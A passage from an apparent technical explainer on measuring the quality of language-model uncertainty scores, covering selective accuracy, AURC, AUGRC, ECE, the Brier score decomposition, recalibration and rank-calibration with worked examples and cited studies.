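Gains at high coverage tend to look small because the system sets few answers aside. The gain over accuracy on all answers equals the share set aside times the difference in accuracy between the kept answers and the rest. At 80% coverage, a gain of 5 points therefore means that accuracy is 25 points higher on the kept answers than on the rest.

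The results of Abdaljalil and colleagues show how misleading selective accuracy can be on its own. They also tested the models on SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check against evidence. GPT-4o mini had a similar acc@80 on both datasets, 44.0% on PubMedQA and 49.4% on SciFact. But its full-coverage accuracy was 48.5% on PubMedQA and 39.5% on SciFact. On PubMedQA, the answers set aside were therefore right about 67% of the time, much more often than the ones kept. On SciFact, the answers set aside were all wrong, so the gain was the largest possible.

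But the SciFact result is weak evidence that the score works in general. When the researchers switched off the step that checks the evidence, the system fell back on a default label and was 100% accurate. This suggests that every claim in their test had the same reference label.

The limits can also expose a mistake or an unstated choice. On SciFact, Flan-T5 was right on 39.5% of all claims, so its acc@80 can't exceed 49.4%, but the reported risk implies 50.4%, a gap too large to come from rounding. The threshold may have kept 78% of the answers or fewer, which would raise the limit to at least about 50.6% (39.5/78).

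Full-coverage accuracy matters most when a table compares methods that produce different answers. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned five versions of the model Gemma-2-9B and used the lowest probability that any version gave to the answer as the confidence score. On TriviaQA questions that came with a passage, acc@80 was 91.5% for this score and 71.0% for one of the alternatives, the entropy of the original model's token probabilities.

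Yet both had an AUROC of 0.850, so they separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. The entropy ranked the original model's answers and the new score ranked those of the fine-tuned versions, so most of the 20-point gap must come from better answers. Little of this can be inferred from acc@80 alone, because reversing the limits gives a full-coverage accuracy anywhere from 57% to 77% for the original model and from 73% to 93% for the fine-tuned versions. A fairer comparison is with the entropy of the five versions' averaged probabilities, which ranked the same answers as the new score. Its acc@80 was 92.0%, slightly higher than the new score's.

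### Ties at the cut

Ties cause a different problem for selective accuracy than for the Spearman correlation, because the cut can fall inside a tied group. Take the rounded version of the ten answers from the previous section, with "low" uncertainty for answers 1 to 6 and "high" for answers 7 to 10. A threshold can keep either the first six answers or all ten. The acc@60 is still 83%, but acc@80 also needs two of the four tied "high" answers. Only answer 8 of those four is right, so acc@80 is 75% if it is included and 62.5% if it isn't. For acc@50, the system has to drop one of the first six answers, which gives 100% if it drops answer 4 and 80% otherwise.

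Software usually breaks ties by the order of the answers in the file or at random. File order can bias the result if, for example, the easy questions come first. A random order gives a different result on each run. It is better to take the average over all possible orders, which a simple formula gives. Suppose the system keeps k answers in total, r of the answers before the tied group are right, and it needs m of the b tied answers, of which s are right. The average accuracy is

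(r + s × m/b) / k.

For acc@80 on the rounded scores, this is (5 + 1 × 2/4)/8, or 69%. A researcher can instead report accuracy only at the coverages a threshold can reach, which avoids the choice but makes scores harder to compare.

Ties can also keep coverage low when the score is agreement among a few votes. Badshah and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, Trust or Escalate, in which a language model judges each pair of responses five times, each time with different examples in the prompt. With two options and five votes, the majority has three, four or five, so the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The aim was to accept as many judgments as possible while keeping the error rate to 10%. In practice, Trust or Escalate could accept only unanimous judgments, and its coverage was between 17% and 23% for the four models tested.

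Badshah and colleagues used a continuous score computed from token probabilities and got coverages between 25% and 54%. The earlier method also used a more cautious statistical rule to choose its threshold, so ties don't explain the whole difference. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two coverages were almost the same, 23% and 25%.

More samples don't necessarily solve the problem. Manchingal and colleagues computed semantic entropy from 16 samples per question. It is zero when all the samples have the same meaning, as they did for most questions in CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The researchers wanted to compare methods at the coverage their own method had chosen, 47.6% for Gemma-2-9B. No threshold on semantic entropy could reach that coverage, because even the strictest one kept every question with zero entropy. They had to use the lowest coverage it could reach instead. Picking at random among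 the zero-entropy questions would have given the right coverage, but the picks wouldn't have depended on semantic entropy.

### One hundred maths problems

In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, answered 100 grade-school maths problems four times each. The most common answer was right for 62 of the problems. Kaliaperumal combined seven features, including the share of samples that agreed and the average response length, in a statistical model that estimated the probability that each answer was right.

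| Confidence rank | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 47 | 94% |
| Top 75 | 53 | 71% |
| All 100 | 62 | 62% |

At 50% coverage, accuracy rises by 32 points out of a possible 38, or 84% of the possible gain. At 75% coverage, it rises by about 9 points out of a possible 21, or 42%. The share is lower at 75% because the score picked out a reliable half very well but did not rank the remaining answers usefully. The 25 answers just below the top half include 6 right ones and the last 25 include 9, so setting aside only the last quarter removed more right answers than setting aside the quarter above it would have.

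The counts also put C@80, which Kaliaperumal did not report, between 58% and 66%. Even if the next eight answers after the top 50 were all wrong, 47 of the top 58 would be right, or 81%. The top 75 contain only 53 right answers, so the top 67 contain at most 53, or 79%.

Kaliaperumal fixed the coverages of 50% and 75% before computing the scores, so he could not choose them to suit the result. He also fitted the statistical model five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the problems and scoring only those, so no answer's label affected its own score. But he designed the analysis after he knew which answers were right, and he used the same 100 problems to fit and test the model. He calls the result exploratory until tests on new problems confirm it.

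## Which single number summarises every possible cut-off?

A selective accuracy describes one cut-off, and a different cut-off can change which of two uncertainty scores looks better. Researchers who develop scores rarely know what coverage a future user will want, so they often calculate the error rate at every coverage and summarise the resulting curve in one number.

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace the problem to a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow, who assigned one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a rejected one, and minimised the expected total. Someone has to set the penalty for a rejection, which differs between applications. Nadeem and colleagues avoided setting penalties in 2009 by plotting accuracy against the share of answers rejected and taking the area under the curve. Geifman and colleagues introduced AURC, the version that uses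 error rates, in 2018. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, say they were the first to propose AURC for evaluating uncertainty scores, although they cite Geifman's paper, which already used a variant of it.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk (the error rate among the kept answers) against coverage. These are its points for the ten answers, along with a second error rate that the AUGRC uses:

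| Coverage | Errors kept | Selective risk | Errors kept, as a share of all ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 2 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The AURC is the average of the ten selective risks, which is 0.189 here, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same average. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret it as the expected selective risk when every coverage is equally likely to be chosen.

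Papers calculate the area in slightly different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range, which would give 0.187 here. The difference is negligible in a large test. Some papers also multiply the result by 100 or 1,000.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) gives every answer in a tied group the group's average error, which is equivalent to averaging the AURC over all possible orders of the tied answers. With this method, rounding the ten answers' scores to "low" or "high" raises the AURC from 0.189 to 0.232. The error on answer 4 is now averaged across a group that includes the three safest answers, so the error rate is 17% even at the lowest coverages.

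### Excess AURC

An AURC of 0.189 is hard to judge on its own because AURC depends on accuracy. Even with a perfect ranking, coverage above 60% includes some wrong answers. If the four errors were ranked last, the selective risks at the four highest coverages would be 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, and the AURC would be 0.113, the best possible value for six right answers out of ten.

Accurate models have the reverse problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that if nearly all of a model's answers are good, the area under its accuracy curve will be high even for a useless uncertainty score.

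Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting the best possible AURC from the measured one. For the ten answers, this excess AURC is 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076. A perfect ranking has an excess of zero at any accuracy, so the excess appears to measure only ranking.

Excess AURC is a score's AURC minus the best possible AURC at the same accuracy, but for a poor ranking it still depends on accuracy. In a large test with accuracy a, the best possible AURC is 1 − a + a ln a. A random score has the same error rate, 1 − a, at every coverage, so its AURC is also 1 − a and its excess is −a ln a. That is 0.31 at 60% accuracy but only 0.05 at 95%. A useless score on an accurate model can therefore have a smaller excess than a fairly good score on a weak one. For this reason, Herzog and colleagues use excess AURC as their main measure but report it beside the classifier's overall performance.

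### AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed a different curve in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It plots the generalised risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of answers, as in the last column of the table. This risk can't fall as coverage rises, because accepting another answer never removes an error.

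The area under this curve is the AUGRC. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero at zero coverage, gives an area of 0.12 for the ten answers. This means that, at a randomly chosen coverage, a random question has a 12% chance of getting a wrong answer that the cut-off lets through.

The AUGRC follows exactly from the accuracy (acc) and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2.

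For the ten answers, this is 0.167 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4²/2 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, which matches the area. The first term is the amount that ranking mistakes add, and the second is the AUGRC that a perfect ranking would give. Raising either the accuracy or the AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers the AUGRC.

The AUGRC is also half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random (possibly the same one twice), either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. For the ten answers, that probability is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. Traub and colleagues leave out the factor of one half.

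### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio puts the area on a scale from a random ranking to a perfect one:

ratio = (random area − actual area) / (random area − best area).

The rescaled area is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and negative for a ranking worse than random. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports an area rescaled this way, following a proposal by Vazhentsev and colleagues. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) also uses a random ranking as a reference for what it calls relative AURC.

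The name doesn't say which curve the authors used or how much of it, and papers differ on both. These are three versions for the ten answers:

| Curve | Random | Actual | Best | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, all coverages | 0.400 | 0.189 | 0.113 | 0.74 |
| Selective risk, coverages of 50% and above | 0.400 | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.60 |
| Generalised risk, all coverages | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.67 |

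With the generalised risk, accuracy cancels out and the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so for right-or-wrong labels it gives no information beyond the AUROC. The other two versions weight mistakes differently depending on where they fall in the ranking. Ratios from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version.

### How much should one confident error count?

An error raises the selective risk at every coverage that includes it. An error in place j of n answers therefore adds (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)/n to the AURC. It adds (n − j + ½)/n² to the AUGRC, and this amount falls by 1/n² from each place to the next.

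| Place of the error among ten answers | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.065 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Traub and colleagues object to the steep rise at the top of the AURC column. Because of it, a system can have the better AURC even though it is less accurate and ranks its answers worse. Two invented systems that each answer ten questions show how:

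| | Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| System B | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.256 | 0.170 |

System A has better accuracy and AUROC than System B, but its most confident answer is wrong, and that one error accounts for 0.293 of its AURC of 0.324. A still scores worse after subtracting each system's best possible AURC, with an excess of 0.259 compared with 0.143 for B.

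Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets. They ranked the scores by AURC and by AUGRC on 500 random resamples of each test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets.

Some of these changes were probably between scores that performed almost equally well. The appendix ranks the scores on the original test sets, and the same three lead under both measures on three datasets. On one of these datasets, iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras), the third and fourth best scores have AUGRCs of 0.0437 and 0.0439, so a slightly different sample could swap them.

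A clearer case comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One system had a confidence score learned during training. The other ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The first system had higher accuracy and ranked its answers better, but the second had the better AURC. Only four of the first system's 446 errors fell within its most confident 27% of answers, but those four were enough to reverse the comparison. Those four images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the AURC may have penalised the system most heavily for answers that were not clearly wrong.

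Herzog and colleagues study programs that detect malicious Android apps and refer doubtful cases to an analyst. They chose excess AURC over AUGRC because it puts more weight on confident errors, which stay accepted, with no alert, however many doubtful cases the analyst reviews. The choice made little difference to their results, since the two measures ranked the methods similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91.

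Their argument is strongest for someone who will act only on the very top of the list. At 80% coverage, an error in first place and an error just inside the cut-off raise the error rate equally. The first one counts for more in the AURC only because the average also includes very low coverages, where one error is a large share of the few answers included. If nobody would use the system at 2% coverage, there is little reason to weight that coverage as heavily as 80%. Traub and colleagues suggest using a partial area when some coverages are irrelevant.

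*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that with unlimited data the AURC is the error rate with each error multiplied by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher than that answer's. The multiplier averages 1 over all answers. It is 0.69 for an answer in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the boundary of the most confident 1%, and it has no upper limit. The multiplier for AUGRC, scaled to the same average, is 2G, so it never exceeds 2.

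Zhou and colleagues also examined how well a limited test set estimates the true AURC. The usual estimate is biased in general, but it converges on the true value as the test set grows. They prove a bound on its error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n), where n is the number of test examples. This is slightly slower than the 1/√n rate for an ordinary average. In their experiments with batches of 8 to 1,024 examples, the estimates approached the value for the full test set. A simpler approximation that Franc and colleagues had proposed for training stayed well below that value.

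### When the ROC and risk-coverage curves agree

The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every cut-off. Ding and colleagues proved that if two systems have the same accuracy, the first has the higher ROC curve throughout exactly when it has the lower risk-coverage curve throughout. ("Higher" and "lower" here allow the curves to touch.)

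The proof compares the systems at the same coverage, where both accept the same number of answers. If the first accepts fewer wrong answers, it must accept more right ones. Both systems have the same totals of right and wrong answers, so the first system's point on the ROC plot is higher and further to the left. The second system's ROC curve therefore can't be higher everywhere. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

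When one curve is better throughout, the same system has the better AUROC, AURC and AUGRC. If the curves cross, which system is better can depend on the measure, even at equal accuracy. Suppose two systems each get six of ten questions right. One has its errors in places 3, 8, 9 and 10, and the other in places 5, 7, 8 and 9. The first has the better AUROC, 0.83 against 0.79, but the worse AURC, 0.208 against 0.187. It also has the better AUGRC, 0.12 against 0.13, because the AUGRC formula always gives the same ranking as the AUROC when accuracy is equal.

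The theorem doesn't cover systems with different accuracies. Ding and colleagues show what can go wrong in that case, using an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 pictures. They counted its 300 least confident right answers as wrong, which leaves a system that is no better at any cut-off and worse at many.

| | Original | 300 more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 92.3% |
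| AUROC | 0.937 | 0.981 |
| AURC | 0.0044 | 0.0061 |
| Excess AURC | 0.0033 | 0.0030 |
| AUGRC | 0.0039 | 0.0043 |

The last two rows follow from the published figures and the formulas above. The AUROC improves because the new errors are easy to spot, and the excess AURC also improves slightly. Only the AURC and AUGRC get worse, as they should when a system makes more errors. When systems give different answers, one can therefore score better on a measure of ranking alone by making extra low-confidence mistakes.

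### Expected cost instead of area

Estienne and colleagues argue that an area is the wrong summary for people who will use the scores to make decisions. They return to Chow's approach. If accepting a wrong answer costs 1 and rejecting any answer costs γ, the average cost per question is

selective risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage).

The first term is the generalised risk. Averaging the expression over all coverages gives AUGRC + γ/2, so the AUGRC already measures an average loss. But the average includes cut-offs that are poor choices at that γ, such as accepting every answer when the penalty for rejecting one is almost zero.

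The values of the scores matter too, because someone who treats the uncertainty as the probability of an error should accept an answer only when its uncertainty is no higher than γ. If γ is 0.45, the system with the original scores accepts answers 1 to 6, one of which is wrong. Its loss is 0.1 for the error plus 0.45 × 0.4 for the four rejected answers, or 0.28. If it halves every uncertainty, it accepts all ten answers and the loss rises to 0.40. The AURC is 0.189 in both cases because halving the scores doesn't change the order of the answers.

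The penalty for rejecting an answer, γ, is often unknown, so Estienne and colleagues average over many values of γ instead of many coverages. In their family of measures, ECUAS, the setting n controls the weight given to confident errors. At n = 0, with an open-ended set of possible answers, a right answer with uncertainty u receives a penalty of u and a wrong one u − ln u. The logarithm resembles the multiplier in the AURC, but it depends on the uncertainty the system reports instead of the answer's place in the ranking. At n = 1, the measure equals the error rate plus the Brier score. This sum is 0.57 for the ten answers and 0.63 after their uncertainties are halved.

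One study tested language models on 455 trivia questions and checked the answers by hand. For the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, confidence from token probabilities and the model's stated confidence had almost the same AURC (0.025 and 0.024), but their ECUAS values at n = 0 were 0.27 and 0.46, where lower is better. Someone who used the stated confidence as a probability would have made much worse decisions than someone who used the token probabilities, and the AURC did not show this.

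However, at least one AURC in the same table must be wrong. The table lists 0.673 for a model with an error rate of 0.231, but even the worst possible ranking would give only about 0.57. This doesn't affect the mathematical argument, but it is a reason for caution about the table's other AURC values.

The argument applies to people who use the scores as probabilities. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not suit someone who sets the cut-off from labelled data and doesn't need to interpret the scores. Halving every uncertainty would also halve that person's best cut-off, so they would accept the same answers.

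Some errors also do more harm than others. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the AURC and excess AURC can't reflect this, because they depend only on the sequence of right and wrong answers. If answer 4 were a wrong medicine dose and answer 10 a wrong film date, swapping the two would leave the AURC at 0.189, although the system would now reject the dangerous answer first. The paper instead uses the area under a curve of average benefit, in which each error counts according to its harm. This requires an estimate of harm for every question. The paper's estimates come mainly from language models that compared questions in groups of four, so the results depend on those models' judgments.

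### Which summary to use

The choice depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| How well does the score separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the accuracy? | AUROC |
| How often does the whole system let a wrong answer through, averaged over coverages? | AUGRC |
| How often are accepted answers wrong, averaged over coverages, including very low ones? | AURC |
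| How far is the ranking from the best possible ranking of the same answers? | Excess AURC, or a prediction rejection ratio with its curve stated |
| How accurate are the answers at a coverage already chosen? | Selective accuracy |
| What will decisions cost when the cost of a rejection is known? | Expected cost |
| What will they cost when it is unknown and people use the scores as probabilities? | ECUAS |

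## How do these measures differ from calibration metrics?

Unlike ranking measures, which need only an order, calibration metrics need a confidence that people can read as a probability. The confidences for the ten answers run from 0.95 for answer 1 to 0.20 for answer 10.

Many uncertainty scores aren't on a probability scale. Semantic entropy, for example, can be greater than 1. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, leave out calibration error because their confidence scores need not be probabilities. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) first converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 with an order-preserving formula. A different order-preserving formula could change the calibration error, but the AUROC would stay the same as long as the formula created no ties.

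### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the accuracy, ignoring its sign. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

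These are the ten answers in two bins split at 0.5:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1 to 6 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 or below | 7 to 10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.033 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.06. Answer 7 has a confidence of exactly 0.5, so it goes in the lower bin under the definition in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Putting it in the upper bin would give an ECE of 0.04.

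The number of bins matters much more:

| Bins of equal width | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the ten answers | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE on a given set of answers. With one bin, the ECE is just the gap between the average confidence, 0.62, and the accuracy, 0.60, so overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. With ten bins, most bins contain a single answer. The accuracy in such a bin is 0 or 1, so even a perfectly judged confidence of 0.7 differs from it by 0.7 or 0.3.

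A larger test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared several kinds of confidence on the same 842 questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. With 15 bins, the ECE was 0.050 for a score computed from the models' internal states and 0.037 for stated confidence. With 10 bins, the values were 0.034 and 0.033, so most of the difference came from the choice of bins.

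Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, replaces the bins with a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence and sets the amount of smoothing from the data. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* uses it for this reason.

ECE must average correctness and confidence within each bin before comparing them. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes ECE as the average difference between each single answer's correctness and its confidence. Taken literally, that description would give 0.34 for the ten answers, regardless of the number of bins. It would also give 0.48 if every answer had a confidence of 0.6, even though those scores would be perfectly calibrated.

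### Two altered sets of scores

The first section gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6. The table compares those constant scores with the original scores and with a second altered set, which replaces each original confidence x with 0.9 + 0.1x. This compresses the scores into the range from 0.92 to 0.995 without changing their order.

| | Original | All 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.1x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | −0.57 | undefined | −0.57 |
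| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| acc@80 | 75% | 60% on average | 75% |
| acc@50 | 80% | 60% on average | 80% |
| Average confidence | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.962 |
| ECE, one bin | 0.02 | 0 | 0.362 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.06 | 0 | 0.362 |

*JUCAL* (2026) calls a replacement like the constant scores "absurd" because it makes the ECE zero by discarding the original scores' information about individual cases. The squeezed scores rank the answers exactly as before, but their average confidence is 36 points above the accuracy. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a model's confidence never exceeds 0.001 on 10,000 answers but the AUROC is 1.

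A ranking measure gives the same value after any strictly increasing change to the confidences, such as halving them, squaring them or squeezing them into a narrow range. The value of a calibration metric generally changes, because it depends on the confidence values themselves.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the correctness label, and lower is better. Answer 1 has a confidence of 0.95 and is right, so it contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. Answer 4 has a confidence of 0.80 and is wrong, so it contributes 0.64. The ten contributions add up to 1.665, with 38% coming from Answer 4, which gives a Brier score of 0.1665.

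The Brier score uses squares because they reward an honest probability. Suppose a system gives a group of answers the same confidence p, and a share q of them are right. Their average squared difference is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The expected score is lowest when p equals q, so the system can't improve it by stating a confidence other than its best estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

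The equation also separates two sources of error. The term (p − q)² penalizes a confidence that differs from the group's accuracy. The term q(1 − q) remains even when the confidence equals that accuracy. It is zero if all the answers in the group are right or all are wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when half are right. A score that separates right answers from wrong ones makes the second term small.

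Averaging over groups and rearranging gives a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. If w is a group's share of the answers and a is the full-coverage accuracy, then

Brier score = Σw(p − q)² − Σw(q − a)² + a(1 − a).

The calibration term, Σw(p − q)², measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The resolution, Σw(q − a)², measures how much accuracy varies from group to group, and more resolution lowers the Brier score. The base-rate term, a(1 − a), depends only on how many answers are right. (Many papers call the calibration term "reliability" and the base-rate term "uncertainty", which has nothing to do with the model's uncertainty scores.)

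The decomposition is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. In a simple example, answers 1 to 6 all have their average confidence of 0.80, and answers 7 to 10 all have their average of 0.35. The table compares this version with the two altered sets. The squeezed set starts from the same two values.

| Confidences | Calibration term | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
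|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.163 |
| All 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.98 and 0.935 | 0.201 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.359 |

The Brier score of 0.163 is 0.0035 below the 0.1665 of the original scores because the decomposition ignores differences within each group. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) warns that the three terms may not add up to the Brier score when a researcher bins continuous scores, and cites work that adds two terms to close the gap.

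The constant 0.60 has a better Brier score than the squeezed pair, although only the squeezed pair ranks the answers. Siegert constructs a milder case with six equally common true probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.55 in steps of 0.1. The forecaster gives the first five correctly but says 1 when the true probability is 0.55. This mistake doesn't change the order, so the AUROC stays at 0.73, but it raises the Brier score to 0.215, worse than the 0.21 for a forecaster who always gives the overall average of 0.3.

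The Brier score assesses calibration and resolution together, as Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, so on its own it doesn't show whether a system has poor calibration or poor ranking. Li and colleagues list it with ECE as a measure of calibration, which leaves out resolution. The same ambiguity arises when the Brier score is used as a training target. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on it, and the model's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise.

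Differences in accuracy also make Brier scores harder to compare. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than the 0.1665 of the ten answers, even though its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Reporting the three terms separately avoids this problem.

Even then, resolution doesn't measure ranking quality, because it squares the differences in accuracy and so doesn't depend on whether the more accurate group has the higher confidence. Swapping the two confidence values in the example, so that answers 1 to 6 get 0.35 and the others 0.80, leaves the resolution at 0.082 but lowers the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.21. The swap does affect the calibration term, which rises from 0.005 to 0.261.

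*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this kind of split from squared differences to other strictly proper scores, including the logarithmic score.

### Recalibration and order

Recalibration replaces each score with a new one, using a map learned from answers whose correctness is known. If it applies the same strictly increasing map to every score, the order of the answers doesn't change, so every ranking measure stays the same.

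Platt scaling is a common example. It turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)), with A and B fitted to known labels. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) use it in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* to convert an entropy with no natural scale into the probability that an answer is wrong. They say it preserves the ranking, which is true if A is positive. If a score tends to be higher for the opposite outcome to the one being predicted, the fitted A will usually be negative, which reverses the ranking. This could happen with the total probability of an answer's tokens, which had an AUROC of only 0.40 when Ren and colleagues tested the older model PaLM 2 on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

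Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every option's probability and rescales the results to total 1. If every question has two options, this preserves the ranking, because the new top probability strictly increases with the old one. With more options, the new top probability also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, and another has ten, with 0.93 on one and the remainder spread evenly over the other nine. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.60 and 0.55, reversing their order.

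Rescaling scores separately for each group of questions can also change the overall order of the answers. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) rescaled the scores of several methods within each task. The strictly increasing rescalings left all 140 within-task AUROCs unchanged but altered how scores from different tasks compared with each other. In 239 pairs of methods, one method did better on every task. That method could still lose on some mixtures of tasks in 66 of these pairs when raw scores were used, but in none after rescaling.

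Binning can make the ranking worse within a single set of questions. Histogram binning replaces each answer's score with the accuracy of its bin. With the two bins above, answers 1 to 6 get 0.83 and answers 7 to 10 get 0.25. This reduces the ECE on these answers to zero, but the ties lower the AUROC and the acc@80, as rounding the scores to "low" and "high" did earlier.

More bins can make the result look better than it is. With ten bins, each of the ten answers gets a confidence equal to its own label, so the ECE is 0 and the AUROC is 1, but only because the map reproduces the labels it was fitted to. It changes the confidence of answer 4 from 0.80 to 0, and would do the same to any new answer with an original confidence of 0.80.

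Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins but doesn't allow the map to decrease. It starts with the labels in order of confidence and merges neighbours wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. For the ten answers, this gives:

| Answers | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 7 and 8 | 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New confidence | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |

The AUROC rises to 0.90 because merging answers into groups turns some ranking mistakes, such as placing answer 4 ahead of answers 5 and 6, into ties. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that isotonic regression never lowers the AUROC on the answers used to fit it. This guarantee does not extend to new answers, where a tie may hide a real difference.

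*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that recalibration can correct the calibration term but can't recover distinctions that the original score lost. For example, if every answer has a confidence of 0.6, any recalibration map will give every answer the same new value.

### Rank-calibration

In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues propose a test that falls between ranking and calibration measures. They call a score rank-calibrated if answers with higher uncertainty are less correct on average. The scores don't have to be probabilities, and the correctness labels can be grades rather than just right or wrong.

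Let reg(u) be the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u. A score is rank-calibrated if, for every u,

share of answers with uncertainty ≤ u = share of answers whose reg is ≥ reg(u).

For example, an answer at the cutoff for the least uncertain 10% should also be at the cutoff for the 10% with the highest expected correctness. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average absolute difference between these two percentages, expressed as fractions, so the best value is 0. A continuous score unrelated to correctness has an RCE of 0.5.

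Nobody knows reg(u) exactly, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by sorting the answers into bins of equal size and comparing each bin with the others. With five bins, the ten answers give:

| Answers in bin | Accuracy | Other bins at least as accurate | Other bins no more uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 3, 4 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 5, 6 | 100% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
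| 7, 8 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 9, 10 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The RCE is the average of the last column, 0.20. Like the ECE, it depends on the bins. With two bins of five answers each, accuracy falls from 80% to 40% as it should, so the RCE is zero.

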